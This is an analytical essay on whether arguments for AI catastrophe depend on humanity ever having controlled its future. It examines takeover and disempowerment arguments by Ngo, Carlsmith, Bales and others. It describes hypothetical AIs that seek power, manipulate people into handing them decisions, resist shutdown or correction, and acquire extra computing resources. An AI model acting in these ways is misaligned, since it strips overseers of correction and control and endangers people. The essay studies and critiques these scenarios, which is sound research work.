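# Whether arguments for AI catastrophe need human control of the future, or only human survival and interests

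## What loss-of-control arguments claim, and the objection that humans never had control

A loss-of-control argument claims that artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than humans, will come to determine what happens to human civilisation. Its proponents usually count this outcome as an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. The phrase "loss of control" now appears in academic work and in the safety policies of AI companies such as Meta and xAI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss it at length rarely establish what control is and what exactly people stand to lose.

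Some critics reply that humanity never controlled its future, so it has no such control to lose. If they are right, loss-of-control arguments are about the wrong harm. AI could still be dangerous, since it could kill or impoverish people who never had that control. But anyone who wanted to keep the warning would have to restate it in terms of something people do have, such as their lives, welfare or property. How much of the case for catastrophe would remain depends on what the original arguments are.

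### The second-species argument

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo 2020) gives one of the more careful versions of the loss-of-control argument. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Ngo argues that humans have more control over the world than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs may become better than humans at the tasks that keep humans in control. If those AIs do not want to obey, humanity drops to second place behind them. Ngo calls this the "second species" argument, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same worry the gorilla problem.

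Ngo defends the claim that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all four of these premises hold:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, so that the AIs aim at outcomes people would not want and pursue them at the expense of what people do want.
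4. If people build such AIs, the AIs will end up "gaining control of humanity's future".

Ngo expects AIs to be goal-directed because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour. He expects them to be misaligned because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are poor. Such AIs could gain control through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination. A single AGI could seize power after technological breakthroughs, or several misaligned AGIs could gradually come to have more influence than humans and any aligned AIs. The likelihood of either outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate politically.

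Ngo closes by ranking the premises by confidence, assuming for each one that the earlier premises are true. The order, from most to least confident, is 1, 4, 3, 2. So Ngo was surer that misaligned superhuman agents would gain control if people built them than that people would build them at all. Someone who objects that humans never had control can accept that AIs might gain control of the future, but question whether humans would lose any as a result.

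The wording of the argument leaves it open to that question. Ngo's informal summary ends with humanity losing "the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future". The loss is of an ability, and the value of the future matters only as what that ability would have produced. None of the four premises mentions death, suffering or poverty. The outcome is bad because the AIs want things that people would not want (premise 3), and they end up in a position to get those things (premise 4). These premises could support a different conclusion, though Ngo does not state it separately.

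Later arguments have similar wording. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) has a section on "losing control of the future to AI systems", and considers a slow version in which people do not quite notice until society depends almost entirely on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) drops the assumption that AIs seek power. In its scenario, machines become more competitive than humans at labour, decision-making, art and companionship. The feedback mechanisms that used to favour human influence break down there, which leads to a "loss of control of our own civilization".

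*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a scenario in which humans remain numerous and materially prosperous but lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone would not count, since people who delegate a decision normally keep ways to change the rules or take the authority back. The only harm the scenario guarantees is the loss of influence, so a critic who thinks humanity never had that influence will find very little in it to fear.

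### The objection in steps

It helps to have a name for the disputed good. Collective steering is what humanity would have if it, or some group acting for it, chose the long-run direction of civilisation and got what it chose. The no-prior-control objection then runs:

1. One can lose only what one had.
2. Humanity has never had collective steering of its future.
3. So AI cannot take collective steering away from humanity.

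The reasoning is valid as long as "steering" means the same thing in all three lines. Its conclusion is narrow, because even if it is true, AI could still make the future far worse, and people could still lose other kinds of control, such as the power to run their own lives.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, stated the objection most clearly in a short forum note. Garfinkel had noticed that talk of AI risk was shifting from humanity being quickly wiped out to humanity losing control of its future, and thought this more abstract idea needed closer examination. Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming should replace foraging, that states should grow, that slavery should become common or that disease should spread. Nobody seems to have chosen the transition to the modern world either, or even to have understood it well. Garfinkel claims more generally that no generation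 gets to choose the future while strong competitive pressures or substantial random drift persist. Garfinkel allows for exceptions, such as the early Christians, whose influence lasted. In discussion, Garfinkel conceded that cultural differences can persist for a thousand years or more, but held that technological and economic change matters more over long enough spans.

Edward Lee's *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion by a different route: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Lee, an engineer with forty years of experience in software, rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the belief that technology results from deliberate top-down design. He sees designers as closer to agents of mutation. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who observed that every fishing boat in Brittany is a copy of another boat and that badly made boats sink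 before anyone copies them, so the sea determines which designs survive. Lee also finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything.

Lee concedes, though, that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker. If so, people have some influence over where the process goes, and they could lose that influence.

Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design and media arts, makes a political version of this objection in Pew Research Center's *Themes from those who expect tech will not be designed to allow...* (2023), a collection of experts' comments. He writes that humans are not in charge of important decisions now and "rarely or never have been", and he expects existing power structures to take control of AI from the start. His complaint is about who holds power, and it is compatible with a few powerful people getting much of what they want.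 In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson raises a related objection about how much later generations' values would change in any case.

### How farming spread without anyone choosing it

Step 2 is a claim about history, and its defenders' main example is the spread of farming. Guive Assadi explains the mechanism in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper whose research Garfinkel supervised. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations brought the two groups into conflict over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers then moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years of this, nearly everyone in the world farmed.

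Farming could spread across the world without anyone wanting a world of farmers, because each group needed only to want land and food for itself. A band that disliked the change could not opt out for long unless it lived somewhere farmers could not yet reach, such as the Andaman Islands. Stone Age people also lacked the technology to reach a worldwide agreement. Assadi doubts that most people would have agreed to the change, partly because early farmers were sicker and worse fed. The geographer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, since no one made the choice. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

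Recent work on prehistoric Europe mostly supports this picture. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating and limited cultural transmission*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) compared simulations of how farming spread with ancestry estimates from 618 Neolithic individuals. Farming advanced across Europe at about one kilometre a year. The simulations fitted the ancestry data only if fewer than 0.1% of farmers converted a hunter-gatherer to farming each year and the two groups very rarely had children together. Farming spread in Europe mainly because farmers moved into new areas, and only to a small extent because they persuaded hunter-gatherers to farm.

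However, local hunter-gatherers in Anatolia, from where farming entered Europe, took up farming themselves. Ancient DNA also shows who replaced whom but not how, so it can't be used to determine whether farmers won fights or their populations simply grew faster than their neighbours'. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) studied the same transition in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* by adapting a predator-prey model. The University of Bath's press release about that work, *New study challenges the story of humanity's shift from prehistoric hunting to farming*, describes early farming societies as spreading through migration, competition and cultural exchange, and emphasises that humans were active participants. They no doubt were, but a family that decides to clear a field, or to fight for one, is not deciding whether the species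 will farm. Step 2 is only the claim that nobody made that larger decision.

This is still only one case, which is not enough to establish the "never" in step 2. Assadi lists evidence on the other side: some constitutions last for centuries, features of world religions persist without any obvious competitive advantage, and many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that this freedom from competition may be temporary. Modern people live far above subsistence, and technology has changed too fast for competition to eliminate the institutions that do badly at any given level of technology. The paper concludes that whether humanity will choose its future is an open question.

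### Which step each reply attacks

The most direct reply is to deny step 2. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, writes that humans who think and talk about the future they want are now "a powerful force that is able to steer our trajectory", and fears that human reasoning will become weak compared with machine reasoning. Chin and colleagues say that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history. Their best example is the ozone layer. People detected that it was thinning, agreed to ban the CFCs responsible, and enforced the ban. The layer is now gradually recovering.

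That episode shows that humanity can sometimes act on a shared goal. It is weaker evidence that humanity collectively steers its future, because the ban dealt with a single hazard and left the general direction of industrial civilisation unchanged. Chin and colleagues also undercut their own case. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, yet they write that humanity has no defined locus of authority and that its goals "emerge" from the interaction of billions of people rather than being set. By their definition, humanity would lack the goal-setting half of control.

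A more modest denial is easier to defend. According to *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, humans' attempts to shape the world are currently "the only goal-directed process influencing the future". This can be true even if no one ever got the future they wanted. Farmers, kings and merchants had conflicting goals and produced a world none of them had planned, but humans did all the planning. If AIs had goals of their own, humans would no longer be the only planners. The objector can grant all this and keep step 2, since being the only planners is much less than steering the future collectively. Whether the objection succeeds then depends largely on which sense of "control" the original argument needs.

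Another reply does not dispute step 2 but challenges how the objection uses step 1. A reader of Garfinkel's note suggested that misaligned AI might destroy humanity's potential to control its future. This loss requires only that the potential exists. A medical student who has never treated a patient can still lose the chance to become a doctor. Step 1 remains trivially true, because the student did have the chance, but it no longer supports the conclusion that nothing of value has been lost. The reply also changes the baseline for judging a future with AI, from the human past to what humans might have achieved without a disaster.

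How much potential there is to lose is hard to say. Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so strong that groups can ignore their competitors. On the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

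Assadi gives no numbers, but someone who put each factor at two thirds would get a bound of about 30%. Leaving extinction and AI takeover aside, they could then give humanity at most a 70% chance of choosing its future. Assadi thinks AI could also help, since AGI systems with stable goals might finally let a civilisation hold to its values. If some group of humans decided what those goals were, Assadi would count that as humanity choosing its future.

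One can also accept all three steps and change the harm by restatement, which means replacing a premise or conclusion about control with one about another good.

### Garfinkel's three versions

Garfinkel's note offers three replacements for "losing control of our future":

- If people handle AI badly, even the most powerful individuals will have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
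- If people handle AI badly, future people may be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating strongly and then making some decisions permanent, and may miss it.

Only the version about dissatisfaction doesn't depend on control. The version about influence concerns a loss to individuals rather than to the species, and the objection is weaker there because people plainly do have some say over their own lives. Garfinkel illustrates the difference with *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in a simulated world. These humans may have little less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less over their own lives. The version about a missed opportunity is the same as the potential reply, but Garfinkel adds that missing the chance is bad only if the generation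 that got to choose would have chosen something better than what would have happened anyway.

Garfinkel also points out that none of the three outcomes depends on misalignment. Even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended, each outcome could still result from political failure, much as the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Garfinkel therefore thinks that anyone who believed technical alignment was nearly enough to secure human control of the future should give relatively more weight to work on coordination.

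Garfinkel did not mean this as reassurance, and thinks the AI transition could turn out much worse by present values than farming was by the values of hunter-gatherers. The note is most useful for separating whether the outcome will be worse from whether people will have less freedom to choose it, two questions that the phrase "losing control" combines. The answers can differ, since a benevolent AI could give humans a very good future without giving them any say in it, and humans who kept their freedom could choose a terrible one. The objection that humans never had control bears on the question about freedom. A restated loss-of-control argument has to make its case about outcomes, and a writer can check it against three tests.

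1. **No control concept remains in the premise.** The premise that names the harm must not contain control under another name, such as "disempowerment", "influence" or "ability to shape". The power of AIs may still figure as a cause, because the objection concerns what humans had and not what AIs might get.
2. **The premise is still plausible.** "The AIs gain control of humanity's future" and "the AIs kill everyone" are different predictions, and evidence for the former is not automatically evidence for the latter. An AI with complete power might have no reason to use it that way.
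3. **The conclusion still follows, and it is still a catastrophe.** A generation of unusually dissatisfied people would be a serious harm, but if their grandchildren could put things right it would not be an existential catastrophe. The restated premise has to be bad enough, and permanent enough, to support the conclusion that the control premise used to support.

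## Finding what "control" means in each premise

To restate an argument, a writer first lists its premises and underlines every word for control, such as "control", "power", "disempower", "influence" and "steer". Beside each word, the writer notes who has the control and over what. A single sentence can contain two meanings, as when Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, fears seeing "humanity permanently disempowered by AI systems we've lost control over". Here "control" refers to developers' control over their AI systems, and "disempowered" refers to humanity's loss of power. Developers do have some control over their systems, so the no-prior-control objection can only be about the disempowerment.

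### Four senses of control

Policy documents usually use "control" to mean control over AI systems, which is the ability of developers or users to direct, correct or shut down an AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count control as lost when nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, and people could regain control only at enormous cost or not at all. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower threshold, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI's behaviour. "Steer" there refers to steering an AI, not the future of humanity, so the word alone doesn't show which kind of control a writer means.

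The meaning of "control" can change even within policy documents. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues set aside what they call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that human control weakens. People in this case lose control over the decisions, though they might still be able to switch off every one of the AIs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both passive and active cases in a single definition, so anyone who uses it has to say which they mean.

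Personal control is a person's power to shape their own life and surroundings. It is close to what Bengio and colleagues call autonomy, the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. They cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI, three months after they began working with it. This is a modest loss of skill and not yet a loss of freedom, but the clinicians had the skill beforehand, so the objection does not apply to losses of this kind.

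Collective steering means that humanity successfully chooses its own long-run direction. It is the only kind of control that the objector says humans never had. People can fall well short of it and still influence history, as voters, inventors and shoppers do. The distinction matters because many premises that seem to need collective steering need only this kind of influence.

Potential for steering is the chance, raised in reply to Garfinkel, that humanity could still come to steer its future. In writing on existential risk, "potential" usually means something else. Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Toby Ord the definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and explains this as a drastic fall in the value of the paths that civilisation could realistically take. Potential in this sense is potential for a good future, which humans might get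 from a benevolent AI without steering anything.

Carlsmith also sees a problem with both kinds of potential. If a future counts as open just because someone could choose it, a wonderful future remains open under a totalitarian regime that will never choose it. Accounting for how likely people are to choose each future avoids this result, but then the size of the loss depends on how good the future was going to be anyway. A writer who says that AI would destroy humanity's potential for steering therefore needs some view of how likely humanity was to use that potential.

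### Bales's three kinds of disempowerment

"Disempowerment" is as ambiguous as "control". Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from a distinction in political theory between power over people and power to do things. Someone has power over others if they can get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Someone has power to do things if they can take a broad range of actions. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, then defines three ways in which AI takeover could disempower humans:

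- **Domination** is being under another's illegitimate power. A good basketball coach has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. An AI that forced people to work for its own ends would dominate them.
- **Incapacitation** is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties. An AI could do this to people without giving them a single order, by taking the resources they need.
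- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation. In Bales's example, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galactic civilisation in which humans have no say.

Domination and incapacitation are losses of personal control, so the objection does not apply to them. Disenfranchisement looks much more like a loss of collective steering, but the influence that humans lose requires less than steering does. For Bales, humans keep their influence if they shape civilisation through democratic consultation, one dictator's whims or any other process in which they play a central part. Humanity could have had that kind of influence throughout its history without ever collectively steering. Bales also measures the loss against what humans would otherwise have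 had, rather than what they had before.

The choice of baseline matters most in the galaxy example. No human has ever had a say in what happens across the Milky Way, so people would lose only a say they might have gained, and someone has to argue that they would have gained it. Bales leaves it partly open whether such a case should count as disempowerment, since humans could still run a flourishing society on Earth. Also, not every loss of human power is a harm. Bales distinguishes a cruel dictator losing control of a society from its citizens losing democratic control.

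### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they apply this definition to people, companies and the whole human species. The definition also requires that success not be inevitable, so nobody controls the sunrise, even though anyone could make it a goal and succeed every morning. Someone who wins an honest lottery isn't in control either, because they couldn't win reliably.

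The authors list four requirements for control. Their example of an office that should stay within two degrees of 20°C can illustrate all four:

1. **Setting and re-setting goals.** Someone has to choose the temperature and be able to change it when circumstances change.
2. **A working control loop.** The system must repeatedly sense its surroundings, decide what to do and intervene, as a thermostat does when it measures the room and switches on the heating.
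3. **Requisite variety.** This term from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, means having enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances occur. A small heater lacks it on a very cold day.
4. **Goal alignment.** The goals of the parts must fit with one another and with the goal of the whole. A heater and an air conditioner set to different temperatures may work against each other.

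Failures of this sort are common. People miss trains, governments lose elections and societies suffer epidemics, so Chin and colleagues conclude that losses of control long predate advanced AI. They also argue that humans can lose control without AIs gaining it. For example, a court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may become worse at reaching sound verdicts, even though no AI runs the court.

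This definition quickly answers the objection, because people do achieve many of their goals and AI could take that ability away. But it also weakens the warning, because even missing a train counts as a loss of control, so a loss of control need not be a catastrophe. Chin and colleagues think that whether people can recover from a failure of control matters more than whether it happens. A writer who uses their definition should therefore say who would lose control, which goals they could no longer achieve, and whether the loss would be permanent.

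Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and re-set the goals that determine its future, which is nearly the same as collective steering. They mention the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as examples of humanity setting goals. Those are real attempts at collective choice, but they do not show that humanity reliably achieved these goals.

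Their historical example, the growth of Christianity in third-century Rome during the Plague of Cyprian, is weaker. Christians cared for the sick, while pagans often abandoned them. On their reading, the population saw that Christianity set better goals for society. But the same events also fit the kind of historical change the objector has in mind, in which religions compete and one grows partly because more of the people in its care survive.

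Chin and colleagues base their worries about AI at this scale partly on evidence about individuals. They describe a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change lasted after they went back to a chronological feed. Chin and colleagues argue that even a modest bias, compounded over years and whole populations, could change what humanity wants. The experiment is good evidence about what influences people's opinions, which is a matter of personal control. It is only indirect evidence about humanity's goals, since other influences might cancel out the effect.

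### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith argues that all six premises below may come true by 2070, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold. The argument is still a standard target for critics. For example, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out and criticises a version of it. In this table and the next two, the premises are shortened and the control words are in italics.

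| Premise | What the control words mean | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become feasible to build AIs that plan, that outdo the best humans at tasks which bring *power*, and that understand what gaining *power* over humans would achieve. | Power that AIs might gain | No |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such AIs. | No control word | No |
| 3. It will be much harder to build such AIs so that they never seek *power* in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Power that AIs might gain. "Unintended" implies imperfect control over AI systems | No |
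| 4. Some deployed AIs will seek *power* in unintended ways and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage. | As in premise 3 | No. The harm is in dollars |
| 5. Some of this *power*-seeking will grow until it permanently *disempowers* roughly all of humanity. | A loss of human power, of a kind the premise leaves open | Only if the power lost is collective steering |
| 6. This *disempowerment* will be an existential catastrophe. | Whatever it meant in premise 5 | As for premise 5 |

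In premises 1 to 4, "power" always refers to the AIs' power, so a writer can leave those premises as they are. Whether the argument needs human control depends on what "disempowers" means in premise 5.

Carlsmith defines power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Money is one example. Individual people have some power of this sort, and they could lose it. Carlsmith also compares humans' position under AI with that of chimpanzees today, who have very little power compared with humans even though no single human or institution rules the world.

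The comparison with chimpanzees counts against reading premise 5 as humans losing the collective ability to steer their future, because chimpanzees never chose the direction of their species. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, although chimpanzees are much smarter than mice. If humans would be disempowered in the way chimpanzees are, the objection does not apply to premise 5.

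But the comparison describes relative power, and a group can become relatively weak while keeping everything it had. Someone who reads premise 5 this way avoids the objection but needs a separate reason to believe premise 6, that the outcome would be a catastrophe.

Something like collective steering does appear when Carlsmith discusses premise 6. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AIs may be the right path for humanity, but wants it to be one that "we *chose*, on purpose". An objector can fairly ask who "we" are, since no such group chose farming. Carlsmith's remark limits the argument to disempowerment that AIs impose on people, but it isn't one of the six premises, and they can hold without it.

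### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* often uses "align" where other papers use "control," so "align" goes in italics too. Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, whether the system is an economy, a state or an AI.

| Claim | What the control words mean | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
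| 1. Human action *influences* large societal systems, which *shape* our collective future. These systems are fairly well *aligned* with human preferences, though not automatically. | Human influence short of steering. "Aligned" describes how far people get what they want | No |
| 2. Two things keep the systems *aligned*: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought. | Voting and buying are influence short of steering. Dependence on human labour is not control at all | No |
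| 3. If the systems need humans less, humans will be less able to *align* them, and outcomes may drift from what people want. | A loss of the influence described in claim 2 | No |
| 4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for humans, AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively. | No control word | No |
| 5. Misalignment in one system can make others worse, as when economic *power* *influences* policy. | Power within the economy and the state, whoever has it | No |
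| 6. Growing misalignment would probably leave humans *disempowered*, unable to command resources or *influence* outcomes, perhaps even unable to sustain themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe. | Mostly personal control. "Outcomes" could also refer to the direction of civilisation | Only if "outcomes" means that direction |

An objector could accept nearly all of this. The paper's own example is coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy it because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, keep a complicated supply chain going. A customer doesn't need to steer the coffee trade, only to have money, which most people earn through paid work. If AI did that work instead, the customer might lose the coffee without humanity losing any ability it once had to steer.

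The paper says that societal systems have produced seizures of property and even genocide, but that these systems always relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. So its argument most needs a baseline in which economies and states depended on people, whether or not people were in charge of them.

The phrase "loss of control of our own civilization" in the paper's executive summary is much more open to the objection than the six claims are, but a writer could delete it and keep most of the argument. Steering matters more in a milder scenario, in which people stay rich but lose relative economic influence. The paper's case that this scenario is harmful depends mostly on humanity's inability to direct economic resources towards ends it has chosen.

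### AI Impacts' argument from inferiority

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* is much shorter. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote it in 2024 for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research group. They begin with cars, which people may soon rarely drive because machines will do it better, and suggest that machines may replace human judgement in other areas for the same reason.

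| Step | What the control words mean | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions. | No control word | No |
| 2. People will therefore probably *allocate* most decisions to AIs, where competence matters. | "Allocate" concerns who makes particular decisions, which people often do now | No |
| 3. AIs will often be able to take decisions that nobody meant to *allocate* to them, by *manipulating* situations. | A failure of control over AI systems, and perhaps a loss of personal control for the people concerned | No |
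| 4. If AIs make most decisions, humans will lose *control* of the future. | Collective steering | Yes |
| 5. If humans do not *control* the future, it will be bad by human values. | Collective steering | Yes |

The objection is stronger against this argument than against either of the longer ones. It directly contradicts step 4, since humans cannot lose collective steering they never had. It also creates a problem for step 5. If humans have never controlled the future and aren't about to start, step 5 implies a bad future with or without AI. Anyone who thinks an unsteered future could turn out well has to reject step 5. Many people think unsteered history has produced things worth having, such as modern medicine.

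The obvious repair is to replace step 5 with the claim that a future shaped by AIs whose goals conflict with human values would be bad by those values, whoever shaped the past. But the five steps don't include the claim that the AIs will have such goals, so the repaired argument needs an extra premise about misalignment. The word "control" had made that premise seem unnecessary.

Step 4 also has a problem that would remain even if humans had always steered their future. As AI Impacts notes in a counterargument, people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, even if it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. Chin and colleagues' distinction between whoever sets a goal and the system that achieves it helps explain why. A passenger in a self-driving car makes almost none of the driving decisions but chooses the destination. By Chin and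 colleagues' definition, the passenger is in control if the car reliably gets there.

So the number of decisions that AIs make is a poor guide to who is in control, which is why step 3 matters more than step 2. An AI that manipulates its passengers into going somewhere else has taken control of the destination as well as the driving.

### When the meaning shifts between premises

The commonest mistake in loss-of-control arguments is to let "control" change its meaning halfway through. Written out, it looks like this:

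1. Developers will be unable to correct or shut down some advanced AIs.
2. So humans will have lost control.
3. If humans have lost control, humanity can no longer decide its future.
4. So humanity will no longer be able to decide its future.

Line 2 follows from line 1 only if "control" means control over AI systems. Line 3 is plausible only if it means humans collectively steering civilisation, or at least influencing where it goes. If "control" has the same meaning throughout, one of the steps needs more support. Chin and colleagues complain that writers often blur these two kinds of control and imply that losing control of AI leads to losing control of the future, when it is not always clear how it would.

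*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, points out that a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. This may be a problem for the chatbot's developer, but it does not deprive humanity of its future. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for the paper calls the term "loss of control" "poorly defined to date".

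The shift is also easy to make with a stricter definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition from the International AI Safety Report, which concerns AI systems that people can regain control of only at extreme cost or not at all. A footnote says that permanent losses of control will vary in severity but are likely to lock in worse futures indefinitely. This does not follow from the definition, because copies of an AI might survive on scattered computers, where people could never find them all, and still have little effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues are more careful, because they define loss of control without mentioning its consequences and then treat the marginalisation or extinction of humanity as possible outcomes about which experts disagree.

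Bales finds the same kind of mistake in arguments which assume that AIs can gain power only if humans lose it. That is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but one party can gain the power to do things without another losing any. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and powerful, and the patients become more capable too. AIs are usually expected to seek power because it helps them achieve their goals, which is a reason to expect them to seek the power to do things, and they could gain that without disempowering humans.

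In both cases the writer can repair the argument by adding and defending the missing premise. Bales describes two ways to do this for power. One is to argue that AIs would seek power over humans, either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. This is most plausible if the AIs could overpower people but still have something to gain or fear from them, and if force works better for them than trade. The other is to argue that AIs would take or use resources in ways that leave people without what they need. This is more likely if the AIs' goals are very large in scale and have no natural stopping point. Bales considers the existing arguments for the strongest versions of these claims speculative.

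When "control" means control over AI systems, the missing premise has to connect a particular failure of control to its effects on the wider world. Bengio and colleagues name three features of an AI's situation that affect how much harm it could do: the importance of the systems it works with, the resources it can reach, and its permissions. The same failure could therefore matter much more in some settings than in others. For example, an AI agent with access to cloud computing might be able to obtain more computers for itself, whereas a customer-service chatbot lacks that opportunity.

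Replacing each control word with its full definition makes shifts in meaning easier to catch. "We will lose control of AI, so we will lose control of the future" becomes "Developers will be unable to correct or shut down the AI, so humanity will no longer choose the long-run direction of civilisation and get what it chose". The longer version makes it obvious that a step is missing between the two claims. It also exposes the assumption that humanity has been choosing its direction until now. Changing the ending to "so people will die" removes that assumption and the objection to it, but the writer still has to explain why an AI that nobody can shut down would kill anyone.

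## Restating the argument as a threat to human survival

The simplest restatement replaces loss of control with death, because people can lose their lives whether or not humanity has ever controlled its future. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) already centers on an argument of this kind, with two premises that don't mention human control. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that "if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity".

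But the paper's definition of "destroy humanity" does contain one. The authors, who are all philosophers, distinguish four outcomes:

- extinction, in which no humans remain
- near-extinction, in which the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years
- loss of autonomy, in which AIs become so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny
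- loss of control, in which AIs govern humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives

In the paper, "destroying humanity" covers all of these except loss of control. The argument could therefore be sound even if AI never killed anyone, and someone who doubts that humans ever controlled their destiny could still dispute part of it. The authors invite readers to substitute their own terms, and note that a stricter notion of doom makes doom less probable. A survival version needs the stricter notion:

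1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will kill all or nearly all humans.
3. So AI systems will kill all or nearly all humans.

This version refers only to the AIs' power, so the no-prior-control objection does not apply. "Nearly all" needs some care, because a small group of survivors might recover, and a disaster from which humanity recovers is not an existential catastrophe.

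The best-known argument of this kind is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental work, using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Soares said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that building such an AI anytime soon would be "a death sentence". Yudkowsky and Soares mean death in the ordinary sense, so their claim doesn't need to be narrowed to be about human survival. It is more limited than Cappelen and colleagues' premise 2 in one way, since it covers only AI that people build with methods and understanding like today's. Cappelen and colleagues don't treat premise 2 as certain, and they estimate how likely it is to be false.

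### The bridge from AI power to human death

If the harm is loss of control, a takeover is the harm. AI systems that have seized effectively all power have left humans without any, and the argument needs little more. If the harm is death, the takeover is only a means, and the argument needs a further premise that connects power with killing:

*AI systems with enough power to kill all or nearly all humans will do so, either on purpose or as a side effect of something else.*

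This is the bridge premise. It is an unstated part of premise 2 in the two-premise version, and Cappelen and colleagues say little about it. They set aside the question of how AIs would destroy humanity, whether with weapons, a virus or slow economic displacement, but they do give reasons to expect conflict. Companies will want AI workers that help them succeed at their rivals' expense, so AIs will learn to favour some people over others. Almost any goal takes physical resources, which are scarce. AIs may also resist people's attempts to control them. Even a harmless AI might not make people safe for long, because if it flew off into space and left humanity alone, the laboratory that built it would go back to work on one it could use.

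Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, accepts that there may be conflict but denies that destruction follows from it. Nation-states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and frequently fight, but that alone gives little reason to think that a state would wipe out humanity if it became extremely powerful. Svarc wants a concrete mechanism by which conflict would lead to humanity's destruction. He also distinguishes two claims about power. The weaker claim, which is plausible, is that power helps agents achieve many different goals. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, yet seeking more is not always in his interest. The survival version of the argument depends on the stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals an AI might have, seeking power is its best option even when doing so destroys humanity.

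Cappelen and colleagues reply that states leave one another alone partly because their victims could hit back. Deterrence works only between roughly comparable powers, and humanity may have no way to deter vastly stronger AIs. They add that their estimates cover thousands of years, over which even states might cause an extinction-level disaster. The point about deterrence is a good one, but lacking a reason for restraint does not give AIs a reason to kill. Pigeons cannot deter people, yet people have not exterminated them. Whether powerful AIs would kill people depends on what they would gain by it and what they would have to give up to avoid it.

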